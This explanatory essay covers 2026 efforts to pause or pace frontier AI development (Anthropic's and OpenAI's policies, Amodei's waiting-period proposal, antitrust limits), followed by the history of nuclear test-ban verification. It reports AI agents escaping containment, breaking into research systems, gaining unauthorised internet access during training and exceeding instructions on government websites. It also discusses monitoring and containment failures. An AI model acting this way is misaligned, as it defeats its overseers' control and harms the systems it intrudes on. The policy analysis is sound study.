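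Williams and Freund also report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to spend heavily or even stop. The same problem affects every conditional pause in which the developer runs its own tests, including OpenAI's. Removing the penalty gives the company less reason to avoid an honest finding, but it also means that a report of unacceptably high risk no longer leads to a stop. The alternative is to have someone else do the testing. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, asks for one.

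Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an open admission to a promise it would probably not have kept. But they criticised the company for letting people believe the commitment was binding, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

A company that expects to break a promise should probably withdraw it. Anthropic's reasoning is also strong evidence against relying on any single company's conditional pause, because it came from the company that had done the most to promote the idea.

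### OpenAI's August pause

When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, they broke into some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI already had a written trigger that might have applied. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the company might already have crossed this threshold.

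OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for such a model. Read literally, this promise allowed OpenAI to resume once it had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them. The framework's more general rule is stricter because it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

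OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several pauses of different scope. Immediately after the incident, the company paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At publication, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour.

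On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, but others met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first finding.

The trigger written in advance therefore explains only part of what happened. It led to tighter security and monitoring for Astra and kept some of the work on hold. OpenAI cited both the July incident and the preliminary finding as reasons for slowing down, but the first stops came right after the incident, before the finding. The two-week pause gave engineers time to strengthen the research systems, test them with attacks and extend the monitoring. OpenAI did not specify what result those systems had to achieve before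 training could restart.

The company described this as slowing the pace of scaling. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's August announcement included a much more precise trigger than the Critical level. If the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

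On 20 September an agent in a training run gained internet access it was not supposed to have. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's timeline. The monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

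OpenAI then widened the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. It explained in a report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption had held. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on doing more adversarial testing. The pause ended on 1 October, after engineers had added blocks in two independent layers.

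News reports at the time instead connected the pause with OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the pause came hours after the disclosure. Public pressure may have affected the timing, since five days passed between the breach and the announcement. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again.

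Of all the stops in 2026, this one is closest to a conditional pause, with a recognisable trigger and stated release conditions. The trigger was a failed assumption, not a capability score. This kind of trigger needs no numerical scale or guess about how fast models improve, but it works only after containment has failed. The agent did little harm on 20 September, but a more capable model might not leave its developers two and a half hours to decide.

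OpenAI has since made stopping faster. A central system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In September, however, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof to developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would go on only while the developer could show that it was safe enough, which is much closer to how a drug regulator works. OpenAI was still writing the detailed rules, and a safety case can contain a false assumption, as OpenAI's own had a week earlier.

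On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Researchers inside the company had raised the concerns. OpenAI stopped the release without pointing to a published threshold that the model had crossed. Jain's bar concerned the model's behaviour, while the levels in the Preparedness Framework measure what a model can do, so a model can stay below every capability threshold and still be too unreliable to release.

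### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons are the best test of the original idea, because the company wrote them in advance and has applied them to real models. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous requests. Eight days earlier it had narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. The explanation is reasonable, but a company that sets both the threshold and the safeguard can always make sure the safeguard is ready in time.

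In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold too. Two months later it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new types of weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The calculation above has this weakness, since a margin large enough for steady growth fails when ability jumps by half. The problem is worse in biology, because nobody has a reliable scale for measuring the margin and testers must not make a real weapon.

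No written biology threshold has stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The lower threshold led to extra safeguards, as it should when the safeguards are ready. Under the current policy, crossing the higher threshold would lead to wider safeguards and recommendations to policymakers, but not a pause.

Anthropic's latest delay concerned hacking, which is not among the four thresholds in its policy. On 30 November, the company postponed the release of its newest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from the same month, that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back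 when something looks wrong. The six-week delay was voluntary. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, so he judged both whether to pause and when the model was ready for release.

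## Speed limits: slowing AI development without stopping it

Governments or companies can slow AI development by requiring a wait between steps, capping the chips developers use for research, or letting developers advance only as fast as their safety work does. Amodei proposes such limits instead of a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026.

Under a moratorium or ban, an inspector looks for activity that should not be happening at all. Under a speed limit the activity is legal, so the inspector has to find out when it happened, how much of it there was and what it was for. Suppose a company must wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for AI research. The same chips may run the same model on day 13 and day 15, so the inspector needs to know both the date and the content of the work to identify a breach.

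Developers also give up less under a speed limit than under a stop, which blocks their next model until the stop is lifted. They can keep training, selling and hiring, and lose only some time. Fewer chips and methods pile up unused because there is no single restart date. Companies can accept a speed limit much more easily, but the time gained may be short.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

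The word "pacing" comes from the statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and gained more later. The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement. They also said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together.

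*Pacing the Frontier* asks for the US government's help with tools for slowing AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for people who run the research to sign. Signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government gets involved.

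Amodei went further in September, arguing that AI companies must slow down. AI's growing role in building its successors and the escape of OpenAI's agents had convinced him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in order.

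The first step was for each company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

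The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei arranged the possible agreements as a ladder, from narrow bans at the bottom to a full pause at the top. This order makes sense because governments can test inspections on a narrow agreement before relying on them for a broader one. A full pause is a long way off, and Amodei would support one in frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

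### Five principles for a federal law

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply to every frontier developer in the United States:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
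3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

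Risk assessments, tests and evaluators would delay a careful company only for as long as they took. The waiting period would be a speed limit in the strict sense. The power to block a model would be a conditional pause written into law, which would start at a capability threshold and end when safeguards improved. Amodei therefore rejects a general pause but proposes letting the state pause one developer at a time.

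He proposes the waiting period because it is hard to define which uses of AI in AI development should be forbidden. Companies have long used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data, and nobody wants to forbid that. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human understanding the process. A waiting period would separate the two cases without anyone having to decide how much automation is too much, because people would have a few months to study each model before it helped to make the next.

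Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points. But Anthropic had recently given safety advocates reason to distrust its drafting. In October, they complained that a bill leaked from the company would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei admitted on 7 December that the clause overriding state law had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He promised that the company would support all five measures (凤凰网科技, *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026).

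### How much time a wait buys

Anthropic has begun applying a short version of the waiting period to itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment that might grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

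A hypothetical example shows the effect of such a wait. A laboratory needs six months to build its first model. Each new model doubles the speed of research, so the next one takes half as long. During the wait, the laboratory keeps working with the best model it is allowed to use. The table shows the month in which it finishes each model.

| Model | No wait | Wait of half a month | Wait of two months |
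|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 9.0 | 9.25 | 10.0 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.0 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models shrink so quickly that infinitely many models would fit into the first twelve months. No real laboratory could do that, but the calculation describes the runaway that people fear from recursive self-improvement. A fixed wait prevents this because the laboratory always works with a model that is at least two weeks or two months old.

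If a new model makes research s times faster, a wait of w months before using it adds w × (1 − 1/s) months to the next round of research, provided that the round lasts longer than the wait. The delay is half the wait when s is 2, but only an eleventh when s is 1.1, or about five and a half days of a 60-day wait. A waiting period therefore delays research little while AI contributes little to it and much more as AI's contribution grows, which is what a speed limit on recursive self-improvement should do.

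Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

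Anthropic's other quantified measure achieves much less. The company delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is separately holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. CyberScoop mistakenly described the pretraining delay as a postponed release. Anthropic plans to spend the six weeks on protecting the next model from theft and on alignment, the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions. According to Constantin, more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

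Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both can be right, because under this speed limit Anthropic gives up a good part of its commercial lead but continues its research, which drives much of the danger.

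### Ways around a waiting period

The proposed legal wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A laboratory could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Seven steps of 10 per cent would almost double an ability, but the wait would never begin if no single step counted as significant. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule would cover every improvement, which he calls generous.

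Companies could also manipulate when the wait starts. Developers keep training a model with reinforcement learning long after pretraining, and an unfinished version may already be better at research than its predecessor. A company could use that version for weeks before choosing to declare training complete. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover unfinished versions, perhaps by starting the wait when a model first passes a set test.

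Rules based on purpose are even harder to enforce. Anthropic's rule forbids research aimed at improving future models, but a new model that fixes training software or finds a better way to make models follow instructions helps improve its successor even if the engineers didn't intend that. A laboratory could also have the new model write training examples for an older one, then immediately use the improved older model for research. Whether that would break the rule is debatable.

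The company could use any of these methods without lying. Evaluators with access to records of a model's activity would notice most of them, so the waiting period depends heavily on the embedded evaluators. They would still need a rule specifying which uses to report, and Amodei's outline leaves much of the drafting of that rule to Congress and the agency.

### Whom the promises bind

Anthropic's wait binds only Anthropic, which can end the experiment at any time. In February 2026, the company dropped a bigger promise, its commitment to stop training. A few weeks before the November essay, it announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. With American rivals a few months apart, its policy left the decision on any delay to Amodei, who chose to slow down somewhat.

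OpenAI has also moved towards limiting the pace of development, but by a different method. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Later that month, OpenAI published its own proposal to require safety cases, which would make progress depend on evidence rather than a set timetable. By then, OpenAI was already slowing down because its own systems had failed. Google DeepMind is a harder case, because the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

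The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to an industry-wide promise. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies voluntarily accepted internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, but none of the accord's main terms limits the speed of development. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quoted a description of the accord as "morally binding" and noted that it left room for later legislation.

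*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president told the audience that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Binding Google, Meta or Musk's company to a waiting period would require a statute, which this administration would have to sign or Congress would have to pass over its veto. By early December, Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

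### Whether companies may agree to slow down

If Congress will not act, the companies might try to agree on a speed limit themselves. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they did any good. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue.

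Safety motives are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the ground that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and held that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing to release them was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

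Regulators have also acted against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. The US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and settled the case that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases. An agreement to slow AI would differ from these cases because it would delay a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that protected it. A judge might take that difference into account, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it.

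Companies still have several lawful options. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, and hope that others follow. Companies can lobby together for a law, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. They can probably agree on common tests or security standards, since judges weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition, but an agreement to limit speed carries much more legal risk.

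The government could remove most of the antitrust risk without a new AI law. The Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Signing an accord at the White House does not give companies the same protection, and an administration that wants them to press ahead has little reason to grant that protection.

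### Too much power, or too little delay

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects that pacing would concentrate power in a few laboratories. Amodei's September essay in favour of pacing partly supports this objection, because it says developers would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company must wait equally long, the leaders stay in front, and smaller companies have less money for audits and evaluators. Congress could exempt companies that are well behind, which would let them catch up faster and spread power more widely. But more laboratories would then reach the dangerous frontier, and the exempted ones would have no experience of following the rules.

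Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, asks who should do the pacing. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He concludes that readers should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. The November essay partly addresses this objection, because agencies would test models and could block one against its developer's wishes. The leaked bill is a reason to wait for the legal text before giving Amodei much credit.

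Other critics think pacing is too weak. Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practice "woefully inadequate", so he sees little to gain from a company racing ahead to spread it. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, which might require threatening to restrict trade. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that without such a threat China would refuse any pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place.

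Lifland also doubts that regulators can decide fairly when a model's safeguards match its abilities, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument, but someone would still have to separate research from serving customers, and capability research from safety research. Gan found the same difficulty in his calculation about restarting after a pause.

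The deepest disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control much stronger AI. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years. He estimates that the legal waiting period Amodei proposes would delay the automation of most office work by five months at most. To gain a year or two, an agency would have to make the wait several times longer or use its power to block new models.

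## Nuclear test bans: how the means of checking shaped what was banned

Governments that wanted to limit nuclear tests had to find out whether somebody had set off an explosion. That is simpler than finding out what a company's chips were doing on a particular day, as inspectors enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development would have to do. Even so, governments took nearly forty years to get from a moratorium with no treaty behind it (1958) to a treaty against every nuclear explosion (1996), which has never taken effect. In between, they accepted a ban that left out underground tests (1963) and a cap on the size of underground tests (1974).

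A nuclear explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Fallout made testing unpopular in the 1950s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. That summer scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for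 a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents.

The moratorium covered tests of every size in every place. It had no agreed text and no inspectors, and nobody built the 170 posts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to begin treaty talks on 31 October but did not agree to the moratorium, and Soviet tests went on until 3 November, as Ogle (1985) recounts in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would voluntarily hold back while the talks continued.

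American officials never knew whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the testing moratorium. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told President John F. Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". In August a panel of scientists reported that secret Soviet tests were feasible, that no evidence showed whether any had taken place, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing.

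On 28 August 1961 Soviet radio warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, blaming the Western military build-up over Berlin and nuclear tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium. The first bomb exploded on 1 September. Soviet scientists set off 45 bombs in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, at about 50 megatons, is still the most powerful human-made explosion. They must have spent months preparing the series while Soviet diplomats were negotiating in Geneva.

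The Americans were much less ready. They had dismantled most of their Pacific test site, and on 30 June, two months before the Soviet announcement, they had disbanded the military task force that ran tests there. In Nevada, officials put off drilling new test shafts because journalists might notice. One official warned that news of the work might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. The weapons laboratories charged some of their tunnelling to a research programme on detecting other countries' tests.

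The first American test followed on 15 September, underground. Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet test, which analysts put at 100 to 150 kilotons, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. The scientists who completed Ogle's book after his death argue that even the quick underground response owed a lot to luck, because other projects had kept skilled staff in Nevada. They had an interest in this argument, since they had run tests themselves and wanted the government to pay for permanent readiness, but the delay in atmospheric testing supports their case.

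American acoustic sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, but nobody was monitoring the preparations that gave the Soviet Union its advantage. According to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, Kennedy said early in 1962 that the United States would in future demand inspections for preparations as well as tests, but none of the later treaties banned preparing for tests.

### Earthquakes, explosions and the number of inspections

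A test in the air leaves radioactive debris that the wind carries abroad, so other countries can detect the test. An underground test may leave only a tremor, which seismologists can in principle tell from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. When the event is small, though, background noise hides the first movement at most stations, and the two look much the same.

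In late 1958 US Air Force analysts studied new underground tests in Nevada and concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes that could be mistaken for them. By July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser was telling him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. The Soviet delegates disputed the earthquake count, which was in fact much too high. The count was so secret that American scientists took years to find the mistake.

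A country might also hide a test by muffling it. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb fired in a large enough cavern would press on the walls gently instead of crushing the rock, which would weaken the tremor. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. A panel of experts could not fault the theory but doubted that the method was practical. They estimated that a test of only ten kilotons would need a cavern of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 124 metres across.

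Negotiators therefore agreed that somebody would have to visit suspicious sites, and argued for three years about how often.

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None; each side would use its own instruments |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, and privately 5 | 2 or 3 |

The Western figure of 20 came from a proposal to inspect a fifth of the unexplained events above a certain magnitude, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose a country hides five tests among 100 unexplained events, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. With three inspections, the chance that all of them miss is

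95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 = 0.856,

so the chance of catching the country is about 14 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other quotas, and for a year in which better seismology has left only 25 events unexplained.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching the cheat among 100 unexplained events | Among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 71% |
| 10 | 42% | 94% |
| 20 | 68% | Nearly 100% |

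On these assumptions, explaining three quarters of the events strengthens a quota of three inspections more than raising it to ten would. Something like this happened in 1962, when American research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Air Force had estimated, and Washington reduced its demand for inspections. The Soviet government concluded from the same research that inspections were unnecessary.

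The assumptions are crude. Spies and aerial photographs could have improved the odds by helping inspectors choose sites. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of finding proof.

Khrushchev was the main obstacle to agreeing on more inspections. In a letter of 19 December 1962, he told Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. But he would not accept more than two or three a year. He maintained that more than three would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had some reason to worry, because Eisenhower had said privately that he valued inspections partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs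 that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, so the gap had shrunk to two or three inspections a year. Burr and Montford doubt that closing it would have produced a treaty, because other problems remained.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev insisted on a comprehensive ban. In July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Excluding underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Negotiators in Moscow reached agreement in 12 days.

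Each party checks the others with its own instruments. The treaty also prohibits any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. American and Soviet underground tests sometimes leaked, and each government complained about the other's leaks, but neither returned to testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific until the mid-1970s, and China held its last in 1980.

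The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union made underground testing routine. Kennedy had also hoped to discourage new nuclear powers, but his advisers knew that a determined country could still develop a bomb by testing underground, at greater cost.

Underground tests were hard to check, but there was also a military reason to leave them out of the treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have sunk the treaty in the Senate, wanted to go on testing. They supported the treaty on condition that the government kept a vigorous underground programme and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Remembering how the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, Congress paid until 1993 for ships, aircraft and a Pacific base to keep the country ready for atmospheric tests, though Ogle's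 editors thought the programme had stopped being useful by 1975. Both the inspection dispute and the Joint Chiefs' wishes favoured exempting underground tests, so we cannot tell from the 1963 case alone which mattered more.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit would not apply until the end of March 1976, which gave both sides time to finish larger tests.

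Harold Brown had suggested a limit of 100 or 150 kilotons in 1959. Two months later, in 1960, the United States formally proposed a much lower limit of seismic magnitude 4.75, which it equated to 19 or 20 kilotons. This was also lower than the 1974 limit, and it was set in the unit that seismologists measure, whereas the 1974 limit was in kilotons, which they have to calculate from the magnitude. That calculation depends on the rock at the test site.

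Seismologists usually relate a test's magnitude, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y, with the formula m = a + b log₁₀Y. A widely used version for the Nevada test site is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀Y, while the formula for the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much more of the signal than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan. A lawful 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons and report a gross violation.

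American analysts corrected for some of the difference but disagreed about how much to correct. The American government estimated that even with a good formula, a seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could appear as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The two governments had expected problems of this kind and agreed that neither would treat one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as a violation.

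They had also agreed to remedy this by giving each other the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But they were to exchange these data only when they ratified the treaty, and American doubts about Soviet compliance became a reason for not ratifying. The Ford administration sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, but Jimmy Carter concentrated instead on negotiating a comprehensive ban. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted better means of checking, and in 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". By then the treaty was in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon puts it in an article in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

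Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit. That August Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They used a cable running down a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists can calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens, without assumptions about distant rock.

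A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements at tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to those above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier.

By 1974 seismologists could detect explosions many times smaller than 150 kilotons, so the difficulty of checking does not explain why the limit was so high. A high limit suited weapon designers, who could continue most of their work. The checking problem explains why the limit took so long to become law, although both governments had said they would respect it in the meantime.

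### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996

Some governments first tried to reach a full ban by amending the 1963 treaty, which six countries proposed in 1988. Any amendment needs the consent of the three original parties, the United States, Britain and Russia, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The United States opposed the amendment. Meanwhile, the nuclear powers were stopping their tests one by one, with the last US test in 1992 and the last French and Chinese tests in 1996.

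The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans any nuclear explosion, however small. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty take this to rule out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Under this reading, they may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no such reaction begins.

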